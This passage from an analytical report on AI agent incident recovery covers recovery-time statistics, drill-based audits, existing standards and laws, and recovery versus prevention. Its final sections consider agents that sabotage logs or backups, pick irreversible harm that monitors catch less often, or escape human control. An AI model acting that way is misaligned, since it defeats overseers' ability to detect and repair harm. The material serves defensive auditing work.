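GitLab, which makes software for developers, already uses some of these. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets targets of mitigating more than 80% of its most serious incidents within 30 minutes and detecting more than 80% of them internally. Its "MTTR" is a median over the previous 30 days, not a mean. GitLab also counts the incidents that last over an hour and aims to bring that number close to zero. It measures recovery time from when customers were first affected, if that time was recorded, so slow detection makes the measured time longer.

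The 95th percentile shows how long a bad recovery takes. In Benninghoff's distribution it is 548 minutes, against a median of 70. A retailer with that record would have a median well under a 240-minute target but would still miss the target regularly. *Predictable Software* argues that a system with a slower average recovery but less variation may be more useful than one whose recovery times have a long tail. The longest recoveries also tend to come under heavy load, when they affect the most users.

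An operator with few episodes can't estimate a 95th percentile. Even with 20 recoveries, there is a 36% chance that all of them are shorter than the true 95th percentile. It is better to report the longest recovery and label it as such. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in systems that run AI models, chose the 75th percentile because it found this more useful day to day than extreme cases. The 75th percentile of time to mitigate was about 32 hours in April 2025 and 49 in May. The study attributes the rise to manual intervention, which may be right, but percentiles can also jump by chance from one month to the next.

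The share recovered on time is also uncertain in small samples. If eight of ten recoveries meet a target, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. According to Benninghoff, Davidovič found that medians and 95th percentiles are also poor measures for detecting a 10% improvement. Operators should use these measures to compare recovery with a target and to spot large changes, and always print the number of episodes beside them.

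Estimating the share of harmful actions that go undetected requires seeded faults or audits. Damage that remains after recovery is reported separately from recovery times. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) also separates the two, defining times to detect and recover and then a long-term shortfall that persists after recovery.

Here is how the retailer's report might look after an invented year:

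| | Address edits (R1) | Refunds (R2) | Emails (R4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known episodes | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Recovered within 240 minutes of onset | 10 | 3 | Not possible |
| Median time from onset | 150 minutes | 190 minutes | 15 minutes, to containment only |
| Longest time from onset | 410 minutes | 260 minutes | 20 minutes, to containment only |
| Seeded faults missed | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
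| Residue | 9 parcels sent to strangers | $7,200 | 600 emails |

The emails are probably the retailer's biggest problem, and they have the shortest times in the table only because there is nothing to restore.

Combining the classes would hide this and can make worse recovery look better. Suppose that in one year an operator recovers 90% of 50 R1 episodes and 20% of 50 R3 episodes on time, for a combined rate of 55%. The next year it has 80 R1 episodes and 20 R3 episodes, and the rates fall to 85% and 15%. The combined rate rises to 71%, although recovery got worse in both classes, because a larger share of the episodes were easy ones.

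### Recoveries that have not finished

Some recoveries may still be under way when the retailer writes its report. GitLab's measures include only incidents with a recorded resolution time, so an incident that has lasted weeks doesn't count until someone resolves it. Leaving out unfinished recoveries makes the figures look better, because the longest recoveries are the most likely to be unfinished.

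Statisticians call an unfinished recovery a *censored* observation. We know only that it will take longer than the time that has already passed. Suppose an operator has a target of 240 minutes and eight recoveries. Five finished after 50, 80, 120, 200 and 300 minutes, and three are still going after 100, 260 and 400 minutes.

The unfinished recoveries at 260 and 400 minutes have already missed the target, so they should count as failures now. The one at 100 minutes could still meet it. The true share on time is therefore either four or five out of eight, which is 50% or 63%. Counting only the finished recoveries would overstate it at four out of five, or 80%.

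The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, a standard method in medical statistics, turns the same information into a single estimate. At each time $t_i$ when a recovery finishes, the analyst counts the recoveries that were still going just before it, $n_i$, and the number that finished then, $d_i$. The estimated share still unfinished after time $t$ is:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

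| Time | Still going just before | Finished | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 80 minutes | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 120 minutes | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 200 minutes | 4 | 1 | 45% |
| 300 minutes | 2 | 1 | 22.5% |

The number of recoveries still under way drops from seven to five between 80 and 120 minutes because one finished and another had been under way for only 100 minutes. The calculation includes that unfinished recovery up to 100 minutes, then drops it. The estimated share of recoveries still unfinished at 240 minutes is 45%, so an estimated 55% recovered on time. The median is 200 minutes, the first time at which the unfinished share is below half. Counting only finished recoveries would have given a median of 120 minutes. The unfinished share never falls to 5%, so the operator can't yet give a 95th percentile.

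This method assumes that unfinished recoveries are otherwise like the finished ones that lasted as long. That is reasonable for recoveries that are unfinished only because they began recently, but not for those that staff abandoned as too hard, which an operator should report as failed.

Irreversible harm also needs separate treatment. A leaked medical record can't be made private again, so it belongs in the residue. Counting it as censored would imply that its recovery will finish one day. But an undetected seeded fault can be treated as a censored observation of the time to detect. If the evaluators end a test after 24 hours and nobody has noticed a fault, its detection time is more than 24 hours.

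### Estimating a yearly loss

These measures show where recovery is weak but not which weakness costs the most. For actions with a price, such as refunds, the operator can combine them into an expected yearly loss:

$$L = f\big[\,u\,v\,(T_d+T_c) + k\,(T_d+T_c+T_r)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the number of episodes a year, $v$ is the value of the harmful actions per minute, and $u$ is the share of that value the operator never gets back. $T_d$, $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the mean times to detect, contain and restore, and $k$ is the cost of each minute of disruption. The first part is the unrecovered harm from the exposure window. The second is the cost of working without a reliable system from onset until someone verifies the repair.

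In the retailer's earlier episode, wrong refunds of $300 a minute for 15 minutes totaled $4,500, of which 40%, or $1,800, was not recovered. If disruption costs $10 a minute and lasts 200 minutes, it adds $2,000, so each episode costs $3,800. With four episodes a year, the expected loss is $15,200.

| Change | Loss per episode | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,800 | $15,200 |
| Halve the number of episodes | $3,800 | $7,600 |
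| Halve the time to restore, from 185 minutes to 92.5 | $2,875 | $11,500 |
| Halve the unrecovered share, from 40% to 20% | $2,900 | $11,600 |
| Detect in 6 minutes instead of 12 | $3,020 | $12,080 |

All of these inputs are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If disruption cost only $1 a minute, detecting episodes in six minutes would cut the yearly loss from $8,000 to about $5,100, while halving the time to restore would cut it to about $7,600. The two changes would save the same amount if disruption cost about $8.30 a minute. Halving the number of episodes always halves the loss, because it halves both parts of the formula, but it may be the most expensive change. A retailer comparing these options would have to subtract the cost of each from its savings.

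It would also be hard to tell whether the number of episodes had really halved. If episodes occur independently at an average of four a year, about a quarter of years will have two or fewer by chance.

The times in the formula must be ordinary means, despite their faults, because the total cost depends on the long recoveries as well as the typical ones. If 185 minutes were the median time to restore and the times were lognormal with $s$ = 1.25, the mean would be about 404 minutes and the yearly loss about $24,000. A few episodes aren't enough to estimate the mean precisely, so the retailer should calculate the loss for a range of plausible means. The formula also multiplies averages, so it underestimates the loss if the refunds from the longest episodes are the hardest to recover.

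Undetected episodes could change the result much more. If nobody noticed the error for a day, the agent would issue $432,000 in wrong refunds. At the same recovery rate, the retailer would lose $172,800, more than 11 times the yearly loss it had calculated from known episodes.

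## Auditing a recovery target

In its invented year, the retailer corrected its records within 240 minutes of onset in 10 of 12 known episodes. It calculated that figure itself, so an insurer or business partner who relies on it may want an outside check. An auditor could check three different claims:

- The retailer has set a target.
- It has a process that supports the target, such as backups, trained staff and a written plan.
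- Its recoveries meet the target.

A signed document proves that a target exists, and records and interviews can show that a process supports it. To find out whether recoveries meet the target, the auditor has to time enough of them to rule out luck.

### What existing audits examine

A company might point to several existing schemes as proof that it can recover. ISO 22301 certification covers continuity management. A SOC 2 report, which US accountants write about service providers, covers controls in areas such as security and availability. DORA requires financial firms in the EU to run resilience tests. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a private standard for AI agents.

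| Scheme | Is there a target? | Does a process support it? | Does recovery meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 22301 | Yes | Yes | Only in exercises that the company designs |
| SOC 2, availability | Only if the company has committed to one | Yes | Only in the company's own tests, with no minimum standard |
| DORA | Yes | Yes | In tests at least once a year, with no required pass rate |
| AIUC-1 | No | Partly, through failure plans and logs | No |

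The ISO standard's clause on exercises, copied in *ISO22301-2019-8.5*, requires companies to test their continuity arrangements at planned intervals and after significant changes. They must write a formal report on each exercise and act on the results. But the clause doesn't specify how many exercises to run or what share must finish on time. The retailer could rehearse one power cut a year, miss its target, record some improvements and still satisfy the clause.

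The company also chooses which products the certificate covers. According to ISOQAR's *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), written by a certification body, everything that a covered product depends on is then in scope, even if the scope statement doesn't mention it. If the retailer includes home delivery, its support agent should therefore be in scope, because the warehouse uses the addresses that the agent edits. An auditor who doesn't ask where the addresses come from could easily miss this. (ISO lists a third edition of the standard as a committee draft, so the requirements may change.)

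SOC 2 reports use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires a company whose report covers availability to test its recovery procedures against its own objectives, which come largely from its commitments to customers. The availability category sets no minimum performance level, so a company that promised to recover within a week would only have to support that promise. A type 2 report includes the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked over a period and a description of the tests, while a type 1 report includes neither.

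The processing integrity category fits wrong data better than availability does. It covers whether processing is complete, accurate and authorized, and its suggested checks include whether the company corrects errors promptly. But a SOC 2 report doesn't have to cover every category, and one limited to security and availability could leave out the retailer's wrong addresses.

EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) describes a new suggestion, prompted by ransomware, that managers identify threats to the recovery of their data. An agent that can delete backups is such a threat. However, Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria themselves did not change, and that auditors don't have to assess every suggestion.

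DORA is stricter about how often firms test. All but the smallest financial firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. They must also test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. Some large firms must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years, but those tests mostly show how far an attacker can get, not how fast the firm can restore its data.

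#### The standard for agents

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes written for agents, and it deals mainly with prevention. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and included the July 2026 text in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard calls for outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent can make unauthorized tool calls. It also requires activity logs and plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations.

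No requirement in that text sets a recovery time or calls for a test that rolls back an agent's changes. Because the retailer's agent has permission to edit addresses, it could pass every tool-call test and still leave 600 wrong addresses that nobody can correct in time. AIUC evidently knows that recovery matters, since in the same submission it suggests that financial firms monitor the time needed to detect, contain and reverse erroneous actions, and recommends recurring tests that cover recovery.

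The independence of these audits is also open to question. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a security executive notes that the vendor chooses both the agent to certify and the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, which is a real reason to be strict, at least about insured losses. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first authorized assessor, reports that AIUC also helps the company fix gaps in its controls before testing them. Schellman itself assesses but doesn't advise.

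A certificate can still be useful evidence that someone has tested the agent. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A buyer who cares about recovery should also ask for measured recovery times, because the certificate doesn't include them.

### Amazon's guidance for agents

Amazon Web Services goes further on recovery, though its advice is voluntary and doesn't lead to a certificate. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends setting a recovery time objective for each failure scenario, comparing actual recovery times with it, and deliberately causing failures every quarter in a non-production environment. It warns that recovery mechanisms that work individually can fail when used together.

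A companion page, AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, describes five levels of maturity. RTOs for each scenario, tested through regular exercises, appear only at level four. At level three, staff talk through their emergency procedures but don't carry them out in full. The page also warns against keeping emergency instructions in a system that depends on the agent infrastructure, because staff may be unable to read them when that infrastructure fails.

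The main limitation is that Amazon's examples mostly concern agents and tools that stop working. One suggested cutoff trips when half of the requests to a service fail within 60 seconds, and another trips after five timeouts in a row. But when the retailer's agent writes a wrong address, the database accepts it without an error, so neither cutoff would trip. An operator could follow this advice carefully and still measure only its recovery from outages. The retailer should add scenarios in which every tool works but the results are wrong.

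### Running the drills

A *recovery drill* is a planned exercise in which evaluators introduce a harmless copy of a harmful action and time the recovery. An auditor could use a series of drills to check the retailer's 240-minute target.

First, the auditor writes down what the result will apply to, including the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, the monitoring rules and the backup settings. The retailer keeps these fixed until the drills are over. It's safer to base the scope on the agent's credentials than on the retailer's description of the agent, because trying the credentials on every system will reveal forgotten permissions, such as one to edit customers' loyalty points.

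The auditor then asks for the inventory of actions and their reversibility classes. The retailer should leave the entry blank wherever nobody knows how to undo a change, as RockCyber recommends. Backups aren't a sufficient answer if the effect has already left the system they cover. The auditor also compares the inventory with, say, three months of logs. Any action the agent has taken that isn't in the inventory is a finding, even before a drill has begun.

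Next, the auditor randomly draws drills from each reversibility class separately, so that numerous easy cases don't crowd out the hard ones. For R4 actions such as emails, there is nothing to restore, so those drills test detection, containment and whether the retailer counts the residue correctly. As in the detection tests, the drills should vary the time of day and the speed of the errors. They should also vary which staff are available; AICPA's criteria already suggest planning for the absence of key staff. In some drills, the fault should delete log entries or leave a second working credential behind, to imitate an agent that obstructs recovery.

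The drills should run in a copy of the retailer's systems, since a drill on the live ones could send real parcels to strangers. The copy needs the same permissions and monitoring, about as many records, and simulated customers who keep placing orders and changing their addresses. If it had only 1% of the records, restoration would look much faster than it would be on the live systems. Refunds and emails should go to test accounts.

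Staff know that drills will happen that month, but not when. Alerts have to arrive through the usual channel without any sign that they come from the copy, or the staff on duty will respond unusually fast. One person outside the response team knows the schedule and can call off a drill if a real incident starts, or step in if responders are about to shut down the live agent by mistake.

The auditor takes the times from records that neither the agent nor the response team can edit. The fault-injection program logs when the first wrong change takes effect, and the paging system logs when someone reads the alert. Test actions help confirm containment if they are refused. The auditor should compare the systems' clocks beforehand, since a one-minute difference is a third of the retailer's three-minute containment limit.

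To check the repair, the auditor prepares an answer key that the responders can't see. Suppose the fault puts wrong addresses on 600 records. While the responders work, simulated customers make 80 genuine changes, 20 of them to records that the fault had damaged, so the key covers 660 records. If the responders restored the database to its state before the fault began, they would lose all 80 genuine changes and fail the drill. The auditor also checks a sample of other records, in case the repair damaged them. The clock stops only when the responders have declared the repair finished and the records match the key.

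For some harms, there is no known correct result to check the recovery against. RockCyber recounts that Amazon's engineers found a recruiting model was marking down résumés that contained the word "women's". They removed the biased terms they could find but could not rule out other bias, so they abandoned the model. In such a case, the auditor should record that nobody could verify the recovery, however quickly the engineers worked.

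A discussion exercise costs much less than a full drill. RockCyber suggests one that starts after the harm and walks through only the recovery, with a clock running. This is a good way to find missing steps, but it leaves out detection, and people in a meeting can describe restoring a database much faster than they can do it. The team can also pass the exercise even if it can't finish the recovery, as long as it documents the step where it got stuck. That is sensible for a first exercise, but it doesn't show that the retailer can meet its target.

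### How many drills are enough

Suppose that a deployment recovers on time in a share $p$ of comparable cases and that the drills are independent. The chance that all of $n$ drills finish on time is $p^n$. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 95% needs enough drills that a deployment with a lower $p$ would have less than a 5% chance of passing:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

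The auditor therefore needs 59 drills without a miss. If the auditor allows one miss, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

$$0.95^n + n(0.05)(0.95)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. The last column of the table gives the chance of passing for a very good deployment, one that recovers on time in 99% of cases.

| Drills | Misses allowed | Share on time that a pass shows, with 95% confidence | Chance that a 99% deployment passes |
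|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | At least 5% | 99% |
| 4 | 0 | At least 47% | 96% |
| 29 | 0 | At least 90% | 75% |
| 59 | 0 | At least 95% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | At least 95% | 76% |
| 299 | 0 | At least 99% | 5% |

One successful exercise a year is almost no evidence of reliability. Even four successes a year, at the quarterly frequency Amazon recommends, are compatible with missing the target about half the time. These exercises are still worth running because they reveal broken procedures, but a company shouldn't present them as proof that it reliably meets its target.

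A test that allows no misses also fails many good deployments. A deployment that recovers on time in 99% of cases has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 drills. Allowing one miss in 93 drills fails fewer of these deployments and gives the same assurance to anyone relying on the result.

The auditor has to choose the pass rule before the drills start. Suppose the retailer plans 59 drills, has one miss, and then runs 34 more without another. It has given itself two ways to pass, because it would have stopped at 59 if there had been no misses. A deployment that recovers on time in exactly 95% of cases would then pass about 7.5% of the time, compared with 5% if the retailer had planned 93 drills from the start and allowed one miss.

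If each drill lasts 200 minutes, like the retailer's earlier recovery, 59 in a row take about 197 hours, or nearly five working weeks, for a single class. The retailer could instead run 29 full drills, enough to show 90%, and 59 short ones that end at containment. At 15 minutes each, the short drills would take less than 15 hours, and they would test the stages that limit wrong refunds and emails.

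#### What the drills don't cover

The 95% applies only to cases like those the auditor drew. If all 59 drills involve an agent entering wrong addresses by honest mistake, they are no evidence about recovery from wrong refunds or from an agent that deletes logs. Suppose the list of possible drills leaves out a kind of failure that makes up 10% of real episodes, and the retailer never recovers from it on time. The retailer's true recovery rate could then be as low as 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, even though it passed the audit.

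A team that repairs the same fault 59 times will get faster, so its last drills show how well it handles a familiar fault rather than a new one. The auditor should vary the details and spread the drills across different teams. More drills reduce the uncertainty from chance, but they can't correct for a list of drills that doesn't resemble real incidents.

### Ways to make recovery look better

An operator can pass an audit without recovering any faster. Here is one invented drill, with the auditor's record beside the operator's:

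| | Auditor's record | Operator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 02:00, first wrong edit | 02:40, alert read |
| End of recovery | 06:25, last address verified | 05:50, database loads without errors |
| Total | 265 minutes | 190 minutes |
| Result against 240 minutes | Missed | Met |

Starting the clock late removes 40 minutes from the measured recovery time, and closing the case early removes another 35. Both can look innocent because incident software often starts timing when someone opens a ticket and stops when someone closes it. The auditor can prevent both by starting the clock at the first wrong edit and using the answer key to determine when recovery is complete.

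Choosing easy drills can have an even larger effect. Suppose an operator always recovers on time from easy cases but from only 60% of hard ones, and half of its real episodes are hard, so its true rate is 80%. If only two of the 59 drills are hard, it has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of recovering on time in all of them. With 30 hard drills, its chance would be about one in five million. RockCyber suspects that an exercise everyone finds easy was designed to make the participants look good. The operator can help write the list of possible drills, but it shouldn't choose which ones to run.

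An operator can also declare drills invalid because they missed the target. If it runs 62 drills, misses the target in three and discards those three because of "test problems", it can report 59 out of 59. That would support an on-time rate of 95%, but the full result supports only about 88%. Some drills do go wrong for reasons unrelated to recovery, so the auditor should see a drill's recovery time only after deciding whether to exclude it, and should publish the number excluded.

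Narrow scope is harder to notice because every number in the report can be correct. The retailer could submit an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, then advertise that its "AI support" has passed an audit. Or it could include the refund agent but leave out the second agent that the refund agent delegates large refunds to. The public summary should therefore name the agents and actions that the audit left out as well as those it covered.

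### Evidence to keep and changes that require a retest

Another auditor should be able to recalculate the result from the file. The retailer and its auditor should keep:

- the agent's configuration, including model version, instructions, tools and permissions
- the action inventory, with classes and undo steps
- the list of possible drills, the method of drawing them and every drill drawn, including any called off
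- the original logs, with a record of who could edit them
- the answer keys, the later changes and the results of each check
- the misses, the residue, any repairs to the process and the results of retesting

AIUC recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences, because a model's displayed reasoning may not match how it reached a decision. For the same reason, the agent's own account should not be part of the main evidence.

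An audit result can go out of date quickly. AIUC-1 includes an annual audit, but a retailer might change its agent's model several times a year. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, including changes to models, prompts, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring and scale. It generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if the operator can show that the others haven't changed. For the retailer, that might mean:

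| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Detection and containment drills, plus some full recoveries, because the agent may make different mistakes |
| New tool or wider permission | The inventory, the revocation test and drills for every new kind of action |
| New monitoring rules or fewer staff on duty | Detection and containment drills |
| New database, backup schedule or retention period | Restoration drills |
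| Many more orders | Full drills with larger batches of errors |

A new model wouldn't slow the program that restores old addresses, so most of the evidence about that program would still hold. But the new model might make subtler errors that the monitors miss, or work twice as fast and spoil twice as many records before containment. Either could make the retailer miss a target it used to meet.

Small changes can add up even when none of them seems to need a retest. The retailer should therefore repeat a random selection of drills at least every quarter. It should also ask its model provider to announce updates, because otherwise it may be running a different model from the one the auditor tested without knowing it.

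### What the law requires

Several US measures now require, or will soon require, AI developers to report incidents or submit to audits. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Relevant duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
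| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

None of the duties in the table sets a deadline for repairs. The state laws apply to large developers of frontier models, not to a retailer that uses someone else's model. New York's threshold is annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, so a few hundred wrong addresses would not qualify.

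Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits could produce useful evidence about recovery if they include timed drills, because checking documents alone would not show whether a developer could recover in practice.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord doesn't yet specify what the auditors will check, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. Those standards could include recovery times, but for now hiring an auditor is not evidence that a company can recover quickly.

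A reporting deadline and a recovery target also measure different things. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice one and reports it 14 days later has met the deadline. It could also report on time while the agent is still doing harm. The EU's DORA includes both kinds of limit. A bank must send its regulator a first notice of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, or sooner in some cases, but its own RTO for the affected service might be two hours.

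Reporting mainly helps authorities see what is going wrong across the industry. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes reporting from incident response and warns against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. It also cautions that a reporting deadline can be too short for a thorough analysis. A first report may therefore have to omit the time of onset, which investigators often establish only later. Regulators could ask for a follow-up report with the times of onset, detection, containment and verified restoration, which would give auditors real cases to compare with the drills.

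## How much weight recovery deserves beside prevention

Current audits and laws barely address recovery, so the case for giving it more weight is easy to make. It's harder to decide whether recoverability should be a primary safety metric, one that helps determine whether an operator may deploy an agent and what the agent may do. Advocates mostly want recovery alongside prevention, not instead of it. Vanlightly, for instance, calls remediation a defining characteristic of a safe AI agent. By that standard, an agent with excellent filters isn't safe if nobody can repair the damage it does.

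### The case for a recovery metric

Filters and permission checks miss some harmful actions, and the misses add up when an agent acts often. The retailer's support agent takes 79,200 actions a day. If one in 10,000 is harmful and the checks stop 99% of those, about 29 harmful actions a year get through. Fokou includes saved copies in PARALLAX as a fallback for whatever its checks miss.

Recovery also requires fewer predictions than prevention. In the recorded incidents, misplaced quotation marks, a mishandled link and a wrong database address each destroyed data. Someone would have had to think of three separate checks to prevent them all, but a recent backup outside the agent's reach could have repaired most of the damage in every case. To prepare for recovery, an operator has to list what it could lose, which is usually much easier than listing every way that could happen. Some prediction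 is still necessary, because an operator that has only practiced restoring deleted files doesn't know how well it would correct wrong prices.

A good restore program also puts back the same records whether the agent misread a request, followed an attacker's instructions or pursued a goal of its own, as long as the agent hasn't damaged the program. This is useful because responders often have to start the repair before they know what caused the harm.

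Researchers have neglected recovery too. *Clawed and Dangerous* found that none of ten agent-security benchmarks measures mean time to recovery, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes the literature on its subject as almost exclusively about alignment and prevention. Easy improvements may therefore remain, although neglect alone doesn't show that recovery matters more than prevention.

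In the most ambitious proposal, the blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen writes that "You don't need perfect monitoring if you can undo the damage." The proposal would put a layer of software between agents and every service they use. Agents could read files immediately. An email to a colleague would become a draft, and a new calendar event would stay tentative until someone approved it with a batch of other changes. Purchases, permission changes and messages to outsiders would each need explicit approval. In one example, a recruiting agent's session leaves 17 changes for review, which a person can skim in three to five minutes.

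The proposal would probably catch many ordinary mistakes, but most of it is prevention. If a reviewer rejects a draft email, the email has done no harm, so there is nothing to detect, contain or restore. The right measure would be how often the reviewer approves bad drafts, and that rate could be high if each bad draft sits in a large batch of good ones. miclchen distinguishes the proposal from Rubrik's Agent Rewind on similar grounds, because Agent Rewind restores files and databases afterward and doesn't stop an email from going out. The proposal supports delaying risky actions more than it supports making recovery time a primary metric.

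### Harm with no earlier state to return to

A recovery metric is of little use once a stranger has read someone's medical record, because no response can undo the disclosure. A fast response can still limit other harm from a leak. If the operator replaces a leaked password before anyone uses it, the leak may do no harm. Stopping an agent after it has sent ten patients' files protects the files it hasn't sent, but doesn't help those ten patients.

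Physical injury is similar. Stopping a warehouse robot within a second of it hitting a worker may keep it from hitting anyone else, but it doesn't heal the injury. Treatment and compensation matter, but a fast emergency response isn't enough to make a warehouse safe.

Even an agent that only gathers information can do lasting harm. Vanlightly points out that people and other software may act on its wrong findings. The operator can correct a faulty report in a minute, but a manager may already have dismissed someone because of it.

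Loss of control is the extreme case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If regaining control is impossible, there is no recovery time to measure. The paper argues that changing infrastructure in advance, so that people keep some way to regain control, can move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

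This is a strong reason to invest in recovery but a weak one for making it the primary metric, because prevention has to come first for harm on this scale. An auditor can't run 59 realistic drills of a global loss of control, and recovery could itself require extreme sacrifices, including many lives. The paper also warns that some of these incidents could unfold faster than people make decisions.

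### What averages and availability leave out

*MTTR-A* (2025) adapts mean time to recovery to groups of agents. It measures how long they take to detect that their reasoning has drifted and become coherent again, and argues that this delay increasingly determines safety in real settings. The average is useful for frequent faults that someone can repair, but it can leave out harm that can't be undone. An operator with 999 one-minute recoveries and one leak of its entire customer list could report an average of one minute, because the leak has no recovery time to include.

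Availability has the same gap, because it depends on total downtime and not on the number of failures. Suppose one deployment fails ten times a year for six minutes each time, and another fails once for an hour. Both are down for 60 minutes a year, so both have the same availability, about 99.99%. If every failure exposes one customer's file in its first second, the first deployment exposes ten files a year and the second exposes one.

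Availability misses this because it counts only harm that grows with time. If each failure does some harm $a$ immediately and further harm $b$ for every minute until recovery, then $f$ failures a year lasting $T$ minutes each do a total harm of:

$$H = f(a + bT)$$

For ordinary downtime, $a$ is close to zero, so halving the repair time helps as much as halving the number of failures. Recovery-oriented computing mainly addressed this case. For a leak that is complete in a second, $b$ is close to zero, so halving the number of leaks still halves the harm, but halving the recovery time reduces it by almost nothing. The PocketOS deletion was closer to downtime than to such a leak.

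A fast recovery can also be premature. *SCOPE-DT* (2026) simulated incidents involving agents that work with digital twins, which are software models of physical systems. It compared methods of restricting the agents' authority and giving it back:

| Method | Average delay after the system was ready | Restored too early |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-DT's own method | 4.2 seconds | 0.93% |
| Isolating a fixed local area | 7.2 seconds | 10.64% |
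| Rechecking every policy | 7.4 seconds | 5.22% |
| Suspending everything | 29.0 seconds | Never |

A ranking by speed alone would put suspending everything last, even though it is the only one of these methods that never restored authority too early. SCOPE-DT's own method saves about 24.8 seconds per recovery but has a 0.93% chance of restoring authority too early. That is worthwhile only if an early restoration does less harm than about 44 minutes of delay (24.8 seconds divided by 0.0093). This might be true for an office scheduling system but not for a chemical plant. The restoration times came from models of each method, so the exact figures may not hold for real systems.

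Advocates can answer that operators should publish the slowest recoveries, the undetected harm and the harm that remains after recovery beside the average, which would fix the problem with averages. But the leaked customer list would then show up in the remaining harm, which for leaks depends mostly on prevention.

### Looser permissions as a side effect

People may take more risks with an agent if they think they can undo its mistakes. miclchen's post expects this and counts it as a benefit, because people will be more willing to give an agent access to email if they know its emails will wait for review. The post suggests a sales pitch for companies: "give your agents broader permissions without the risk".

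An undo system can lead an operator to take on more risk than the system removes. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions a year and nobody can repair any of them. The operator buys an undo system that repairs 80, which leaves 20. Reassured, the operator gives the agent access to more services, where it takes another 100 harmful actions a year. The undo system barely covers those services and repairs only 10 of the new actions. The operator now has 110 unrepaired actions a year, more than before it bought the system, though its average repair time may still look good.

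The change can also happen without anyone deciding to make it. Shi and DiFranzo call it "autonomy creep" when an agent's authority expands through default settings, remembered permissions or fewer requests for approval. They suggest making permissions expire so that someone has to reconsider them.

Looser permissions may be worth some extra risk, because an agent that can schedule meetings is much more useful than one that can only read a calendar. Operators can also widen permissions gradually and narrow them again after a problem. This argument is convincing if the operator tests recovery for each new permission before granting it, but not if the operator lets the agent send money because restoring files went well. miclchen predicts looser permissions but gives no data on them, so it is uncertain how often operators would make that mistake.

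### Agents that interfere with recovery

A capable agent pursuing another goal might damage the logs or backups that recovery depends on. Vanlightly and Fokou both give the usual answer, which is to put logs and backups out of the agent's reach.

This works well against careless agents and makes deliberate interference much harder. But recovery systems also run on networks, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that leading models with their safeguards disabled could compromise a hardened test network. As models improve, operators should therefore keep testing whether their recovery systems are independent of the agent.

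An agent could also leave the backups alone and choose harm that they can't repair. miclchen considers a simple estimate of how monitoring and reversibility combine. If monitors catch a share $p$ of bad actions and a share $r$ of actions are reversible, the share of bad actions that cause lasting harm would be:

$$(1-p)(1-r)$$

If monitors catch 90% of bad actions and 80% of bad actions are reversible, 2% cause lasting harm. This assumes that monitors catch reversible and irreversible actions equally well, but miclchen warns that the subtlest actions, such as hiding a secret in a meeting title, may also be the hardest to undo. Suppose monitors catch 95% of the reversible bad actions and 70% of the irreversible ones. They still catch 90% overall, but 6% of bad actions cause lasting harm. If the agent takes only irreversible bad actions, 30% of them do.

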